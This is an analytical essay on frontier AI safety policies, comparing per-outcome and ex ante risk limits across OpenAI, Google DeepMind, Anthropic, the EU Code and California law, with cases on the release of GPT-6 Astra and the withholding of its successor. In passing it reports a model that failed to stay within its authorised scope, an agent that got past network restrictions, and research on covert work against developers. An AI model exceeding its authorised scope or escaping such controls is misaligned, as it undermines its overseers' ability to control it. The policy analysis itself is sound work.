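Under an ex ante limit, the earlier probability of an alarm still counts after the alarm has happened. Under a per-outcome limit it doesn't.

Most published policies consist of if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards before going further. Most of the texts now in force therefore set per-outcome limits, and they rarely state a probability. Anthropic's current policy, however, fits neither a per-outcome limit nor a limit on total risk.

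### If-then commitments

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, it found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many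 well-defended critical systems without human help.

Let m stand for the developer's safeguards and r(x, m) for the conditional risk after result x with those safeguards in place. OpenAI's rule then has the form

r(x, m) ≤ c.

The rule doesn't depend on p(x), the probability of the result, so having thought a Critical result unlikely doesn't help OpenAI satisfy it. It is therefore a per-outcome limit, but c is given as "sufficiently minimized" instead of a number.

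Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a measurable quantity. Its cyber threshold, which Anterola and colleagues quote from the September 2025 version, is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". It covers expected harm relative to a world without generative AI but doesn't define how much harm is severe. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a governance body must approve it before general release. This rule also applies to each evaluation outcome separately and sets no numerical limit.

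A company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and allow a safety margin. They may develop, release or use a model only if they judge each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. If not, they must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use words instead of numbers, and each company decides what is acceptable.

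California leaves even more to the company. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The law enforces whatever limit the company has written down and sets none of its own, so the company has a reason to write a vague one.

A company can also keep its legal commitments in separate documents from its better-known voluntary ones, so breaking a voluntary policy does not necessarily break the law. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in both California and the EU, and Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents.

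If-then commitments require safeguards once a test finds a dangerous capability, but usually require nothing if it doesn't. When a weak test finds nothing, the risk can still be well above 1%, as in the example where the test caught only 20% of dangerous models. A true per-outcome limit would also apply when a test finds nothing. The EU's safety margin partly closes this gap, because signatories have to allow for the limitations of their assessments.

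### Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are if-then commitments. For example, if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unconditionally.

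It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". This test is closer to expected utility than to a risk limit because it weighs r(x) against b(x), so a large enough benefit could justify any risk. It doesn't require a figure for either r(x) or b(x).

Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but not for cyberattack. Anterola and colleagues note that an earlier version deferred the decision about a cyber threshold and that version 3.0 dropped the category. So a finding like OpenAI's about Astra would not cross any of the policy's thresholds, although Anthropic could still act on it.

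Two of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, give probabilities in words rather than numbers. The first is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the models probably don't have seriously wrong aims across most situations without anyone having noticed. The second is that if they do, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the risk from this source is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. If they mean 1% and 70%, it is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3%. Both readings are natural, but a 1% limit would forbid release under the first and permit it under the second.

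### When the estimate is due, and what it covers

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each release. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after recognising those risks. Staff could therefore use such a model for a month before anyone outside the company saw an analysis.

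OpenAI ties its estimates to the safety reviews between stages, so each decision can use the latest results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this is more a goal than a rule. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects the safety-case process to slow its releases.

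None of these policies adds up risk over a year or across the industry. Anthropic discusses the combined risk from all developers, but it uses this as a reason to judge its own share more leniently, not as a total to stay below. The policies also don't average risk over possible evaluation results, so nothing in them works as an ex ante limit. A company that followed its if-then commitments perfectly would still create some total risk, and none of the policies requires it to calculate that total.

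### Who decides after an alarm

OpenAI's framework requires the company to minimise risk, but the company itself decides when it has met that requirement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Senior leadership can reject the recommendation.

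OpenAI's monitoring rules are much more precise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a concern. If the concern looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule doesn't mention probability either, but it has a definite trigger, a deadline and a default. Staff who remain unsure are expected to pause, whereas a developer deciding on a release could treat uncertainty as a reason to go ahead.

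### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. On each criterion, they gave each company a score, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest scorer on each criterion would get 54%.

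| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The area that includes risk tolerance has the lowest ceiling. Stelling and colleagues define risk tolerance as the maximum risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. In their ideal framework, the company links each level of danger to a level of protection that keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance, and pauses if it can't reach that level of protection. This sets a numerical limit on the risk after each outcome. Existing frameworks link danger to protection, but most don't set a numerical tolerance.

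They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Companies might reasonably want that flexibility while the science is immature, but outsiders then can't tell what a company will do, or afterwards whether it kept its word.

The percentages need some caution. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a written commitment may not match what a company does. They also took their ideal from an earlier paper that three of them co-wrote, so a company with a different approach to risk management would score low even if its approach were sound. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote the policy that ranked first. The finding about risk tolerance depends least on these choices, since it is easy to check whether a framework contains a number.

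### Rating release options by expected harm

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a way to quantify the extra harm from cyberattacks due to AI. They calculate the expected yearly harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They then subtract the same figure for a world without AI, add up the results for all types, and adjust the total for how widely the developer releases the model.

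The analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For evidence of capability, it uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. No model from before 2026 had completed it. The analysis then compares the extra harm from a model at the level of Mythos Preview with a benchmark of $1 billion a year.

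| Release option | Result against the $1 billion benchmark |
|---|---|
| Internal use only | Potentially acceptable if controls are strong enough |
| Trusted customers only | Acceptable only if exposure falls to about 1.5% of the public level |
| Public API | Exceeds the benchmark |
| Open weights | Exceeds it, possibly by more than a public API |

The 1.5% implies that public access would cause about $67 billion of extra harm a year, since 1 / 0.015 is about 67. Even if cybercrime without AI costs only $100 billion, the extra harm would be about $13 billion, so public release would still fail the benchmark. This lower estimate accounts only for uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime without AI. Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs themselves, including how much the model helps attackers, and present them as illustrations. If they overstated that help thirteenfold and the $100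 billion baseline is right, public release would roughly meet the benchmark.

For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. For automated AI research, they look for a jump in the rate of AI progress instead of estimating harm.

This is a per-outcome limit in form, because the estimate depends on what the tests found and not on how likely that finding was. It limits expected harm instead of probability. That is more informative when harms vary in size, but it would treat a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster the same as a guaranteed loss of $1 billion a year.

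They also suggest a simpler trigger that needs no dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the simulated attack was distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on a single lucky run, they would require the lower end of the rate's confidence interval to be above zero. However, with the type of interval they chose, any success meets this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.3%. The test can also miss a capable model, since one that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

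### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security reports that the company extended its strictest monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools, and that many Astra workloads stayed paused until their computing environments met new standards. These steps match the framework's requirement for safeguards during development, and OpenAI took them before it was sure that the model was Critical.

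In September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and released it with restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a rollout that began on 3 September with selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities.

A per-outcome limit would have required OpenAI to estimate the risk of this restricted release, given everything it had learned about Astra, and to go ahead only if that risk was below the limit. An ex ante limit would also have required OpenAI to estimate the pre-evaluation probability of a Critical finding and the risk it would have taken after other findings.

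In the running example with a 3% prior, restrictions after an alarm would have to remove about 95% of the risk to meet a 1% per-outcome limit. If the developer also releases after every quiet result, the restrictions would have to remove only 42% to meet a 1% ex ante limit.

The difference was probably smaller for Astra, because OpenAI had some warning. Suppose it thought in August that a Critical finding was 50% likely. A 1% ex ante limit would then allow at most a 2% risk after that finding, compared with 1% under the per-outcome limit.

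Published accounts of the decision do not appear to include a probability of serious harm, either with or without the restrictions, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the release would have met a 1% limit on total risk or on risk after each outcome. OpenAI followed the form of the framework by finding a capability and adding safeguards, but the framework doesn't define when those safeguards are good enough.

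### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests.

The High and Critical levels describe a model's capabilities, so a model doesn't reach a higher level just by overstepping its instructions. This alarm was about how the model tended to behave. The capability levels alone therefore don't explain the decision, which depended on judging the model's alignment, as OpenAI's stage reviews are meant to do.

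OpenAI's decision to withhold the model after an alarming result is compatible with both a per-outcome limit and an ex ante limit, because an ex ante limit never requires a release. Only a release after an alarm could show that a company was averaging over results. Suppose OpenAI had beforehand put the chance of the model failing the tests at 10%. A 1% ex ante limit would then have permitted a release after the failure at any risk up to 10%, if its plan took no risk after any other result. OpenAI may have withheld a model that such a limit would have let it release, or one that no reasonable limit would have allowed.

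The reports don't settle this, because they don't include OpenAI's risk estimate or what it would need to see before releasing the model. Outside assessors may eventually provide some of the missing information. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI announced the agreements after California sued it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the breach of Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

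### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. This was an unconditional limit on risk after each evaluation outcome, although "adequate" was not defined numerically. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its policy.

Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can get the result they all prefer. The risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

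The argument holds only if pausing would add more risk, by leaving the field to others, than Anthropic's own model adds. It therefore justifies continuing when the model is only slightly dangerous and Anthropic's influence on others is large. It is weakest after a serious alarm, when the model's risk is high, which is when the old promise would have mattered most.

The new policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research is so automated that progress has doubled in speed and seems likely to accelerate further.

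- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good.

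If a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. The same alarm about the same model could therefore require a delay one month but not the next because a competitor had caught up, even though Anthropic's model posed the same danger to the people exposed.

Judging each company by the risk it adds can also let the total grow. Suppose five developers each plan a release with an independent 3% risk of serious harm. If any one of them withdrew, its customers would move to the others and raise their combined risk by 2.5 percentage points. Each release therefore adds 0.5 points and stays within a 1-point limit on added risk, but the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry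 in this way. Anthropic has some protection against this. If it relies heavily on such a comparison, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report, and the company must acknowledge any significant absolute risk from its models.

Critics see the change as part of a pattern. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi discusses AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic's actions that seem to conflict with its stated concern for safety. The list includes dropping the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop, and writing a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with his own list, which includes delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and backing California's law. thezvi accepts that Anthropic gave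 up a lot to take these steps. They are good evidence that the company will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they don't replace a rule that outsiders could use to predict when it will do so.

Anthropic has since slowed down, though no rule plainly required it. Amodei announced in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that the company had raised its standards for training new models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company is pausing the general release of new advanced models. Training and release are different stages, and a policy would need to specify which of them a pause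 covers.

According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. OpenAI had also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got past its network restrictions in September. Companies can evidently manage short pauses on their own, but it is much less clear whether one could manage a year-long pause, which a serious alarm might require.

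Amodei's proposed remedy is a law that binds every developer. Companies would have to assess risks before training or internal deployment, and government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Regulators could block a release, or even internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Such a law would remove Anthropic's main reason for making its promise depend on its competitors. As Mathur describes it, the proposal would limit risk after each evaluation outcome, as the company policies do, and regulators would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable.
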